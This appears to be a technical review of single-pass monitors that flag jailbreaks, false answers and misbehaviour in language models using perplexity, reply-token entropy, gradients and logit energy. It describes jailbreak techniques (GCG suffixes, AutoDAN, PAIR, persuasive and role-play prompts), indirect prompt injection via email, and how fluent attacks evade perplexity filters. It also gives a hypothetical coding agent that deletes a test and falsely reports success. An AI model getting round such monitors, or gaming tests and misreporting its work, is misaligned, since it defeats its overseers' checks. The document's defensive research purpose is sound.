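# Detecting abnormal language-model behaviour from a single forward pass: likelihood, energy and activation scores

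## What a forward pass provides and what counts as abnormal

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a string, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text; a small program picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again. Each run also produces many intermediate values that users don't normally see. Some researchers try to turn these values into a warning score that rises when an input is strange, a prompt has bypassed the model's safety training, an answer is false, or the model is misbehaving. This approach is attractive because the network computes the values anyway, so a monitor that uses them needs no second model and no second answer to compare with the first.

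Claims about single-pass monitors are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what counts as a single pass, and even more about what counts as abnormal behaviour.

### From tokens to probabilities

Text enters the model as tokens, word pieces that are often three or four characters long. The model turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a result from that token's vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. Researchers call the layers' output vectors activations and the running sum the residual stream.

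*Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a study of physics shortcuts in model activations, gives the dimensions of two models common in this literature. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of width 3,584, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of width 4,096. One token therefore produces about 100,000 activation values in the first model and 131,000 in the second. At two bytes per value, the activations for a thousand-token prompt to Llama take up about 262 megabytes. Storing all the activations for that study's experiments would have taken up to 1.57 terabytes, so the experimenters extracted them one site at a time. Most monitors use only a few layers and a few token positions.

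After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model can continue only with Paris, Lyon or Rome. Real vocabularies often contain more than 100,000 tokens, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

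| Next token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.60 | 0.844 | 0.17 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.39 | 0.114 | 2.17 |
| Rome | 1 | 2.72 | 0.042 | 3.17 |

Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is close to zero for a token to which the model gave a probability near 1 and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. (Perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal, extends this to a whole text.) Averaging the three surprisals, weighted by their probabilities, gives the entropy of the distribution, here 0.52. Three equally probable tokens would give the maximum, 1.10. If every logit in the table were 10 higher, the probabilities would not change, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logit energy is computed from the raw logits in an attempt to use their overall level, which the softmax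 discards.

### What "without extra sampling" rules out

The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together in one forward pass, which also produces the first token of the answer. Each later token needs another pass. A monitor that covers a 200-token answer therefore uses about 200 passes, but the literature still calls it single-pass. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026), a preprint on detecting false answers, defines the term as one run of the generator per generated token, with no extra generations for the same response.

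Semantic entropy requires more than a single forward pass. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have a model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A language model then compares the answers, and two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other. The score is the entropy of the distribution over clusters. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, give the example of asking for the capital of France. If all three sampled answers are Paris, there is one cluster and the entropy is zero. If they are Naples, Rome and Berlin, there are three clusters of equal weight and the entropy is 1.10.

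The clustering matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Token probabilities mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording, and comparing several answers can separate the two. But if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *Semantic Energy* that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong.

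*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead compares a model's responses to altered copies of a prompt. It builds on the observation that randomly changing a tenth of the characters in a machine-made attack string usually stops the attack from working. The method makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a few characters in each, runs the model on every copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the responses are harmful. It then returns one response that agrees with the majority. N is typically 20 or less. Even with N = 2 and a tenth of the characters swapped, the method cut the success rate of one attack on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1%. The changes also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

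### Four cost classes

The monitors that need the least extra computation use numbers that the model has already produced. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) states in a proposition that the forward pass computes every layer's activations whether or not anyone probes them, so probing adds only the work of running the probe.

Logits are a partial exception, because computing a surprisal score for a whole prompt takes extra work. To continue a prompt, a server needs logits only after the last token, but the score needs them after every token, and the matrix that produces them is large. *Bypass Observation* (2026) estimates that applying this matrix takes V/(12d) times as much computation as one layer, where V is the vocabulary size and d is the width. With V at 100,000 and d at 4,096, that is about two layers, which adds about 6% to the computation of a 32-layer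 model. The estimate is rough because the computation in real layers varies by about 50%.

These methods also require sufficient access to the model. An operator who rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot compute any of these scores. If the interface also returns token probabilities, the operator can compute surprisal but no activation score.

Monitoring with a second model costs more. The usual example is Llama Guard, a classifier that labels prompts and responses against a list of safety categories. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the cost covers the tokens the monitor reads and writes, at prices that differ roughly tenfold between small and large models. The cost also depends on how often the monitor runs. In a ten-message conversation, a monitor that reads each message once processes ten messages, while one that rereads the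 whole conversation after every message processes 55. A perplexity filter also belongs in this class if it computes its probabilities with a separate reference model.

Gradient methods need a backward pass, which runs through the layers in reverse to compute how a loss would change with each of the model's parameters. *GradSafe* (2024) pairs a prompt with the compliant reply "Sure", computes the gradient, and measures its similarity to the gradients of known unsafe prompts. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) applied this method to conversations in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*. The detector needs no generated text, but it takes m backward passes for a conversation with m user turns.

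Methods that generate extra outputs take the most compute. These include semantic entropy, SmoothLLM and Semantic Energy. Semantic Energy replaces probabilities with logits in its final formula but still samples several answers first, so a method with "energy" in its title may need more than a single forward pass.

*HalluSAE* (2026), which detects false answers with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned set), lists the cost of its own method and its rivals on the same hardware:

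| Method | Answers sampled | Cost relative to plain generation |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1 | 1.1× |
| Linear probe on one layer | 1 | 1.3× |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 1 | 2.3× |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency between answers) | 5 | 6.5× |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 10.8× |

These multiples depend on the implementation as much as the method. A linear probe on a vector of 3,584 numbers needs 3,584 multiplications, while the model itself needs billions, so an overhead of 30% must come from capturing and moving the activations. Badu reports an overhead of only 1.2% for a heavier detector on Llama-3-8B, at 24.4 milliseconds per token against a baseline of 24.1. The same comparison lists 120.5 milliseconds for semantic entropy with five samples and 48.2 for an external checker model. These are exactly five times and twice the baseline, which suggests they were calculated from it rather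 than measured. Reading values the model has already computed is still faster than generating new answers, but the precise timings are unreliable.

### Four targets

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) requires any claim about a monitor to specify its target first, and distinguishes between properties of the input, future behaviour and properties of the finished output. Work on abnormal behaviour often treats four different targets as one.

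An input is unusual if it does not resemble the reference set, the examples the builder treats as normal. For example, a page of hexadecimal code would be unusual in a chatbot for railway passengers. Whether an input is unusual depends on the traffic a service normally gets. A monitor can check whether an input is unusual before the model generates any text.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safety training taught it to refuse. Robey and colleagues give an example in which a model refuses a plain request for bomb-making instructions, then complies when the attacker adds a string of nonsense to the end. Whether a prompt is a jailbreak therefore depends on the model's response as well as the prompt. The attack in that example, GCG, succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Vicuna but only about half the time against Llama 2, so a monitor that scores the prompt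 alone can only estimate whether the model will comply.

A model can give wrong answers without being attacked. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes correctly named the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly named G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations, and separate them from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. The distinction matters for any score based on probabilities, because a misconception that was common in the training data can come out with high probability and therefore low surprisal.

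Finally, misbehaviour covers cases in which the model pursues something its operator did not ask for, or misreports what it has done. Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a failing test pass, and it deletes the test and reports success. Deleting the test is reward hacking, which means meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose, and reporting success is deception. The request was routine, and if training rewarded such shortcuts, every token of the output may have been probable. Farquhar and colleagues exclude lying in pursuit of a reward from what semantic entropy can detect, because its cause differs from that of the errors the method targets, even though the symptom is similar.

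### Unusual and harmful are different properties

A philologist's request for a gloss on a line of Old Prussian is rare but harmless. A harmful request can be in ordinary English, such as "How can I read my wife's messages without her finding out?"

This difference was hard to see in early jailbreaks because they were both harmful and very odd. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, cites a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000. It contrasts these with what it calls semantic jailbreaks, which are fluent prompts that have the perplexity of ordinary text and contain no fragment that could be removed to stop the attack. In one example, the user casts the model as a fictional scientist and asks for a story about a villain's chemistry. In another, the user spreads the request over four innocent-looking questions.

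A score that measures how unusual a text is catches the nonsense suffix because the attacker's method happened to produce unusual text. If attackers switch to fluent prose, the score will miss them but still flag harmless users, such as a philologist who has to work in a rare language.

### Anomaly scores and trained probes

An anomaly score measures how far a new case falls outside the reference set, which can be summarised, for instance, by the mean and spread of its activations at one layer. Calculating the score requires no examples of jailbreaks or false answers. Surprisal and entropy don't even need a separate reference set, since the model's training data serve as an implicit one.

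Training a probe requires labelled examples of both good and bad cases. The builder records an activation vector h for each case and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) is near 1 for bad cases and near 0 for good ones. In one of their two set-ups, Kossen and colleagues take h at the last token of the question, so the probe needs only one forward pass and can run before the model generates an answer. To label the training questions, they sample ten answers to each, compute the semantic entropy of those answers, and classify it as high or low. This sampling is needed only during training, and no human has to mark answers right or wrong.

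The choice between a supervised detector and an anomaly score depends on how much the builder knows about future failures. A supervised detector relies on future errors sharing the patterns of the labelled ones, and Farquhar and colleagues object that this often fails in new situations or where people cannot recognise the error. An anomaly score avoids that assumption but doesn't show which departures from normal matter, so a philologist's unusual but harmless input may score as high as an attacker's.

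Some methods described as needing no training fall between the two. GradSafe uses only four reference prompts, but two of them are unsafe (*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, 2025), so it is not fitted to normal cases alone. Labels can also enter through tuning, and a method that needs labelled failures to pick a layer or a threshold is not a detector for failures nobody has seen yet. In the *HalluSAE* comparison, thresholds were chosen on a labelled validation set even for the methods without a training step.

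### AUROC, detection rate and false-alarm rate

Suppose a monitor gives ten normal cases the scores 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and four abnormal cases the scores 5, 7, 7 and 8. AUROC is the chance that a random abnormal case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counted as half. In the notation of Gao, where S⁺ is the score of an abnormal case and S⁻ that of a normal one:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

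There are 40 possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal case. The score ranks the abnormal case as more abnormal in 34 of them and ties in one. A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 34.5/40, or 0.86. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

An operator also has to pick a threshold, which does not affect the AUROC of 0.86. If the alarm sounds for scores above 6, it flags three of the four abnormal cases and one of the ten normal ones, giving a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 4 catches all four abnormal cases but raises the false-alarm rate to 30%. An operator who cannot tolerate even a 10% false-alarm rate must raise the threshold to 9, where the monitor detects none of the abnormal cases.

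Published figures also need careful reading. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of task and model, so a wrong answer scored higher than a right one in about 79% of pairs. Gao tested a monitor meant to detect when agents obey instructions planted in tool output. Its AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 abnormal cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Part of that gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the false-alarm limit applied to tasks with ten attempts each.

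All three numbers also depend on which normal cases are used. Sheta and colleagues tested their gradient detector on 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. Against 183 synthetic conversations about topics such as cooking and travel, the AUROC was 0.98. Against 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, it fell to 0.76, and the threshold chosen on the synthetic set flagged more than 90% of the harmless real conversations. The jailbreaks were the same in both comparisons, so the drop came from the change in normal conversations. The synthetic ones were shorter as well as cleaner, so realism does not explain the whole drop.

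## Scoring text by how improbable its tokens are

The simplest single-pass monitor flags text that a language model assigns low probability. It needs only the surprisal of each token. Researchers first tried it against jailbreaks in 2023, the year GCG appeared.

### From surprisal to an alarm

For a text x of t tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Each term in the sum is the log-probability of one token given all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the average surprisal is the same as for a choice among 20 equally probable tokens.

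Anyone building a detector has to choose which model computes the token probabilities. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, used the protected model. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2, a small open model, for every prompt. A separate scorer needs its own forward pass, but it also works when the protected model's interface returns only text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so a threshold chosen for one scorer does not carry over to another.

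The choice of which span of text to score matters as much as the choice of scorer. For example, a prompt might have 190 tokens of ordinary English with an average surprisal of 3, followed by a 10-token nonsense suffix with an average surprisal of 8.

| Text scored | Average surprisal | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The 190 ordinary tokens | 3.00 | 20 |
| The whole prompt | 3.25 | 26 |
| A 10-token window on the suffix | 8.00 | 2,981 |
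| A 10-token window half on the suffix | 5.50 | 245 |

The suffix raises the whole-prompt score from 20 to 26, a change that would be lost in the variation between harmless prompts. A window that covers the suffix exactly gives 2,981. If the monitor cuts the text into fixed chunks, as Jain and colleagues do, a suffix that straddles two chunks gives each a score of only 245 (last row). Sliding the window one token at a time avoids this. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* evaluates each token by its own perplexity and its context instead of using a fixed window.

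Windows also create more chances for a false alarm. If one normal chunk in a thousand exceeds the threshold and chunks are independent, about 2% of normal 200-token prompts will contain such a chunk, but 18% of normal 2,000-token prompts will. The builder should therefore find the highest window score in each of a set of normal prompts of realistic length, and set the threshold so that only a tolerable share of those scores exceed it.

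The two 2023 papers set their thresholds differently. Jain and colleagues set theirs at the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests. Their filter therefore lets all of those requests through, and flags one only if text added by an attacker raises its perplexity above the threshold. Alon and Kamfonas searched for the threshold that best separated known attacks from normal prompts, so their filter depended on labelled attacks.

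### Nonsense suffixes and ordinary users

Alon and Kamfonas ran GCG on the open model Vicuna with 67 harmful requests and collected 1,407 attack prompts. Nearly 90% of these prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those they treated as real attacks exceeded 200. For comparison, they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts from seven collections, including questions, instructions and code searches. Some of these had a perplexity ten times that of the attacks. The ordinary prompts with high perplexity were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

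Short texts are a problem because one odd token can dominate the average. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which GPT-2 assigns "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Adding one letter, to make "This film is goodd", raises the perplexity to 1,045, enough to trigger a detector with a threshold of 1,000.

To reduce such false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. GCG prompts are long because the suffix follows a complete request, while many harmless prompts with high perplexity are very short. On the test set, the classifier achieved an F2 score of 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000. F2 combines precision and detection rate, with more weight on detection rate. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 real GCG attacks in the test set but none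 of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

Jain and colleagues tested their filters on five chat models with about seven billion parameters each. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and the paper reports that the windowed filter also detected them. They then ran both filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. This table gives the share of those instructions that passed.

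| Scoring model | Whole prompt | 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 97.3% | 96.2% |
| Guanaco | 94.3% | 83.9% |
| ChatGLM | 95.7% | 97.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| Average | 93.7% | 91.1% |

The false-alarm rates average 6.3% and 8.9%. Jain and colleagues call rejecting about one in ten harmless requests untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences instead. Their AdvBench threshold also depends on a single extreme prompt, so one oddly worded request in that list can change the false-alarm rate.

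*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar filter for a different setting, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email that the model retrieves. The filter worked extremely well against the Beam Search attack, which produces unreadable strings, but poorly against Actor Critic, which produces readable ones. The paper suggests that the filter might add no computation, but this leaves out the computation needed to produce logits for the whole prompt.

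### Fluent jailbreaks in the 2026 audit

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published a test of six input-side defences, including a perplexity filter, against fluent jailbreaks. They took 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, such as Reddit communities, GitHub repositories, Discord servers and academic papers, and added some of their own. The prompts include role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios, paraphrased requests and altered instruction prefixes. In one, the user asks the model to speak as the survivors of a plane crash, who must answer villagers' questions about drugs and weapons in exchange for food.

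The experimenters ran six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation. The perplexity filter used a sliding window of 10 tokens and five thresholds, labelled k = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Llama Guard 3 judged whether each response complied with the harmful request, and three people checked a subset of its labels.

The filter raised no alarm in 3,000 records. In 346 of those records, or 11.5%, the jailbreak succeeded. The successes came mostly from two models:

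| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 52% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% |

There were no perplexity alarms, so they cannot explain the fall for Phi-4 or the rise for Gemma. The audit lists another 803 records that a token-ratio heuristic filtered without any signal above the threshold, and it doesn't count these as detections. These records and ordinary variation between runs may each account for some of the difference.

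The 3,000 records are also less evidence than they seem. They come from testing the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, so the 346 successes cannot be 346 different jailbreaks. The audit's semantic jailbreaks also have ordinary perplexity by definition, so a filter for unusual perplexity should find none of them at any threshold. The useful result is that people already share prompts of this kind in public, and that these work on some current models without anyone having to optimise them against the filter.

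Pratap and colleagues go further and call the detection boundary inverted. A perplexity filter relies on attacks scoring above normal prompts, but according to the audit, the jailbreaks score at or below the normal range. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also discard most harmless traffic. For example, if jailbreaks averaged a perplexity of 15 and normal prompts averaged 40, a filter that flagged everything above 14 would flag nearly all normal prompts, and its AUROC would be below 0.5.

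The audit's prompts could plausibly have lower perplexity than harmless ones. Its erasure experiments imply that its prompts average about 400 tokens, and in a long, coherent prompt the earlier text makes later tokens easier to predict. Many harmless prompts are a single short question without that context. The absence of alarms was measured, but the paper gives no perplexity values and describes no set of normal prompts to support the claim of lower perplexity. Alon and Kamfonas offer better evidence for the weaker claim that jailbreaks and ordinary prompts overlap. When they plotted 79 human-written jailbreaks by perplexity and length, the points lay among the ordinary prompts.

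### Why the most probable text can be abnormal

A perplexity filter treats the most probable text as the most normal. A biased coin shows why this is wrong. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time. A head has a surprisal of 0.105 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and a tail has a surprisal of 2.303. The expected surprisal per flip is the entropy:

H = 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

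If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, with an average surprisal of 0.105 nats per flip. Yet this sequence comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any particular sequence with 10 tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance of occurring. A filter for improbable sequences would give 100 heads its lowest possible score, even though someone who saw that result would have good reason to suspect the coin.

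Information theory handles this with the typical set, which contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy:

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log p(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ H + ε

When ε is 0.1 nats, the typical set for 100 flips contains every sequence with 6 to 14 tails. About 87% of runs fall in that range. For any fixed ε above zero, this share approaches 100% as the number of flips grows. The all-heads sequence never enters the set when ε is 0.1 nats.

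Language models can also assign high probability to unusual text. GCG starts with a placeholder suffix of 20 exclamation marks and replaces them step by step. Alon and Kamfonas found that prompts that still contained the placeholder had a perplexity below 18. Users rarely end a request with 20 spaced exclamation marks, but after the first few, the next one is easy to predict.

A serious case of this problem had already appeared in Glow, an image generator that can compute the likelihood of any image. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow gave higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training photographs, yet it never generated anything that looked like a house number. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), which first reported the higher likelihoods, concluded that comparing likelihoods cannot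 identify the training data or inputs like it. It suggested that the models might be capturing low-level statistics instead of what the pictures showed. Glow is also the central example in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019).

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typical sets as the explanation. In a bell-shaped distribution with many dimensions, d, the density is highest at the mean, but almost all samples lie about √d standard deviations away from it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so samples would lie about 55 standard deviations from the mean. An input near the mean would have a very high likelihood but be nothing like a sample.

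Their remedy is a two-sided test. It flags inputs whose average surprisal is too far from the expected value in either direction:

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| > ε

Here M is the number of images in a batch, and the experimenters estimated H as the average surprisal of the training images. They set ε to the 99th percentile of the deviations across many batches of normal images that the model had not trained on. The table gives the share of foreign batches that the test flagged.

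| Model and training images | Foreign images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Printed letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

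False alarms on normal batches stayed between 1% and 5% in these tests. The two-sided test clearly helps when it averages over ten or more inputs from the same source. But a prompt monitor usually has to judge one prompt at a time, and even batches of two gave weak results in most of these cases. Averaging over the tokens of one long prompt is not equivalent to averaging over a batch, because the tokens share a topic and a style. Their surprisals are therefore not independent, and the average settles more slowly. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) concluded that nobody had yet applied typicality successfully to single inputs for normal data in general.

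The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure. PixelCNN predicts an image one value at a time, much as a language model predicts text, and its likelihoods for clothing and letters had almost the same distribution. No threshold on likelihood, one-sided or two-sided, can separate groups whose likelihoods coincide, so none can separate fluent jailbreaks with ordinary perplexity from normal text. A lower limit on perplexity would catch the exclamation marks, but also harmless repetition and well-known passages that users paste in. It would help with jailbreaks only if their perplexity is lower than normal.

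### Scoring the start of the reply

A monitor can also use the probabilities of the reply's tokens. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a difference in the first reply token. After a harmless prompt, one or two candidates usually have nearly all the probability, whereas a successful jailbreak spreads it over more candidates, which raises the entropy.

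The SPD detector records the probabilities of the 50 most probable tokens at each of the first five positions of the reply. It passes the negative logarithms of these 250 probabilities to a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two labelled groups. The paper also describes a downward shift in the logits under attack. Shifting all logits by the same amount would not change SPD's 250 numbers, but it would change the logit energy.

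Despite its name, SPD needs generated tokens. The probabilities at the fifth position depend on the first four reply tokens, so the model must run once over the prompt and four more times to extend the reply. The paper counts this as one forward pass. SPD fits the looser definition of single-pass because it doesn't require generating alternative answers. An operator can hold back the first tokens until the classifier has returned a result.

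Candogan and colleagues tested SPD only on jailbreaks that had already worked on the target model. These included AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm; PAIR, which uses a second language model to refine the request; and PAP, which rewrites the request to be persuasive. The results below compare SPD with the whole-prompt perplexity filter of Jain and colleagues.

| Test set | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, SPD | Vicuna 13B, perplexity | Vicuna 13B, SPD |
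|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG detected | 98.6% | 99.8% | 75.3% | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN detected | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95.8% |
| PAIR detected | – | – | 100% | 79.3% |
| PAP detected | – | – | 0% | 84.0% |
| False alarms, AlpacaEval | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 12.5% |
| False alarms, QNLI questions | 3.6% | 0% | 2.7% | 11.7% |

SPD catches fluent AutoDAN prompts that the perplexity filter misses completely. It raises almost no false alarms on Llama 2 but flags about one harmless prompt in eight on Vicuna. The perplexity filter's perfect score on PAIR is hard to trust, because the paper's text lists PAIR among the attacks that evade this filter. The filter's false-alarm rate of 0.25% on AlpacaEval is far below the 11% that Jain and colleagues measured with a smaller Vicuna, although both teams took the threshold from AdvBench. False-alarm rates for perplexity filters evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

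For commercial models that reveal only the five most probable tokens, Candogan and colleagues used 25 reply positions instead of five. This version detected 87% of attacks on GPT-3.5, 85% on GPT-4 and 91% on GPT-4o-mini, with false-alarm rates of 10%, 9.5% and 13%. The GPT-4 test had only 40 attacks.

All these results depend on labelled attacks. For Vicuna, the training set contained 200 GCG, 200 AutoDAN, 185 PAIR and 5 PAP prompts, along with 400 harmless ones. The number of examples matters less than their variety. When trained on a single example of each attack type, SPD still detected 96.6% of attacks on Llama 2 at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, though on Vicuna it detected only 76% at a false-alarm rate of 23%. The experimenters then left whole attack types out of the training set for Vicuna. Each column below gives the detection rates after training on the attacks named in its heading.

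| Attack tested | GCG only | AutoDAN only | PAIR only | GCG and PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98.0% | 0% | 34.0% | 99.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 98.5% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| PAIR | 5.3% | 0% | 82.7% | 70.7% |
| PAP | 36.0% | 2.5% | 84.0% | 68.0% |

Training SPD on PAIR attacks helps it detect PAP attacks, which are also written by a language model. Training on GCG gives no protection against AutoDAN, and training on AutoDAN gives none against GCG. SPD has therefore learned several signatures in the reply probabilities, one for each family of attacks in its training data, rather than one shared by all successful jailbreaks. Candogan and colleagues reply that retraining takes only seconds once examples of a new family are available, but this helps only after the first such attacks are discovered.

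The training set also needs to cover the types of harmless prompts the detector will see. The Vicuna detector, trained without coding tasks, flagged 67.6% of them. Adding 200 coding examples to its training set reduced this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% even without the extra examples.

Candogan and colleagues also trained the same kind of classifier on activations from the model's final layer instead of the 250 log-probabilities. On Vicuna, false alarms on AlpacaEval fell from 12.5% to 0.25%, and detection of PAIR rose from 79% to 91%. Detection of PAP fell from 84% to 64%, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on five training examples and 25 test prompts. The lower false-alarm rate is better supported, and it suggests that the activations contain information that the top 50 probabilities leave out.

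## Computing energy scores from logits

Logit energy is the negative logarithm of the softmax denominator. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes the energy but not the surprisal or entropy. Several recent detectors for language models use energy scores, a method that comes from image classifiers.

### Energy in image classifiers

An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x), its energy, and gives inputs with low energy a high probability:

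p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here Z is the total of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute Z for images of realistic size, but it is the same for every input, so a detector can rank inputs by energy without it.

An ordinary image classifier estimates how probable each label y is for an image x. It gives no estimate of how probable the image itself is, which is what an anomaly detector needs. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, showed how to get one from the logits. Write f(x)[y] for the logit of label y. They treat this logit as minus the energy of the image and the label together:

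p(x, y) = exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Summing over the labels leaves the probability of the image:

p(x) = Σ exp(f(x)[y]) / Z

Comparing this with the first formula gives the logit energy:

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax, so the classifier's predictions don't change. But adding the same constant to all the logits for one image, which doesn't affect the predictions, does change log p(x). Ordinary training doesn't control this constant, so Grathwohl and colleagues added a second training objective that fits p(x) to the training images. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

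Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skipped the extra training and used the energy of an ordinary classifier as an anomaly score. Their baseline was maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). It takes the probability of the classifier's top label and flags the image if that probability is low. The two scores are closely related:

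log max p(y | x) = E(x) + max f(x)[y]

Adding the top logit to the energy removes the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, because normal images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, which partly cancel when added. In their example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

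The table shows how well each score separated CIFAR-10 images from foreign ones. The detection rates are for a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images.

| Foreign images | Detected, softmax | Detected, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped scenes (LSUN) | 69.2% | 91.7% | 0.957 | 0.984 |
| Places | 40.5% | 59.9% | 0.882 | 0.899 |
| House numbers | 51.5% | 64.4% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
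| Textures | 40.7% | 47.2% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Average of six sets | 49.0% | 67.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |

Energy detects many more out-of-distribution images at this threshold, but the average AUROC hardly changes, and AUROC falls on house numbers and textures. Energy therefore helps an operator who wants few false alarms, but it improves the overall ranking of images much less.

The gain probably has a different cause from the one Liu and colleagues give, which is that energy is aligned with the probability density of the images. In their own comparison, the model of Grathwohl and colleagues was trained to fit its energy to a density, yet that density had an AUROC of only 0.67 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10, while the energy of an ordinary classifier reached 0.91. One possible cause is that unfamiliar images activate the classifier's learned features more weakly and so produce smaller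 logits.

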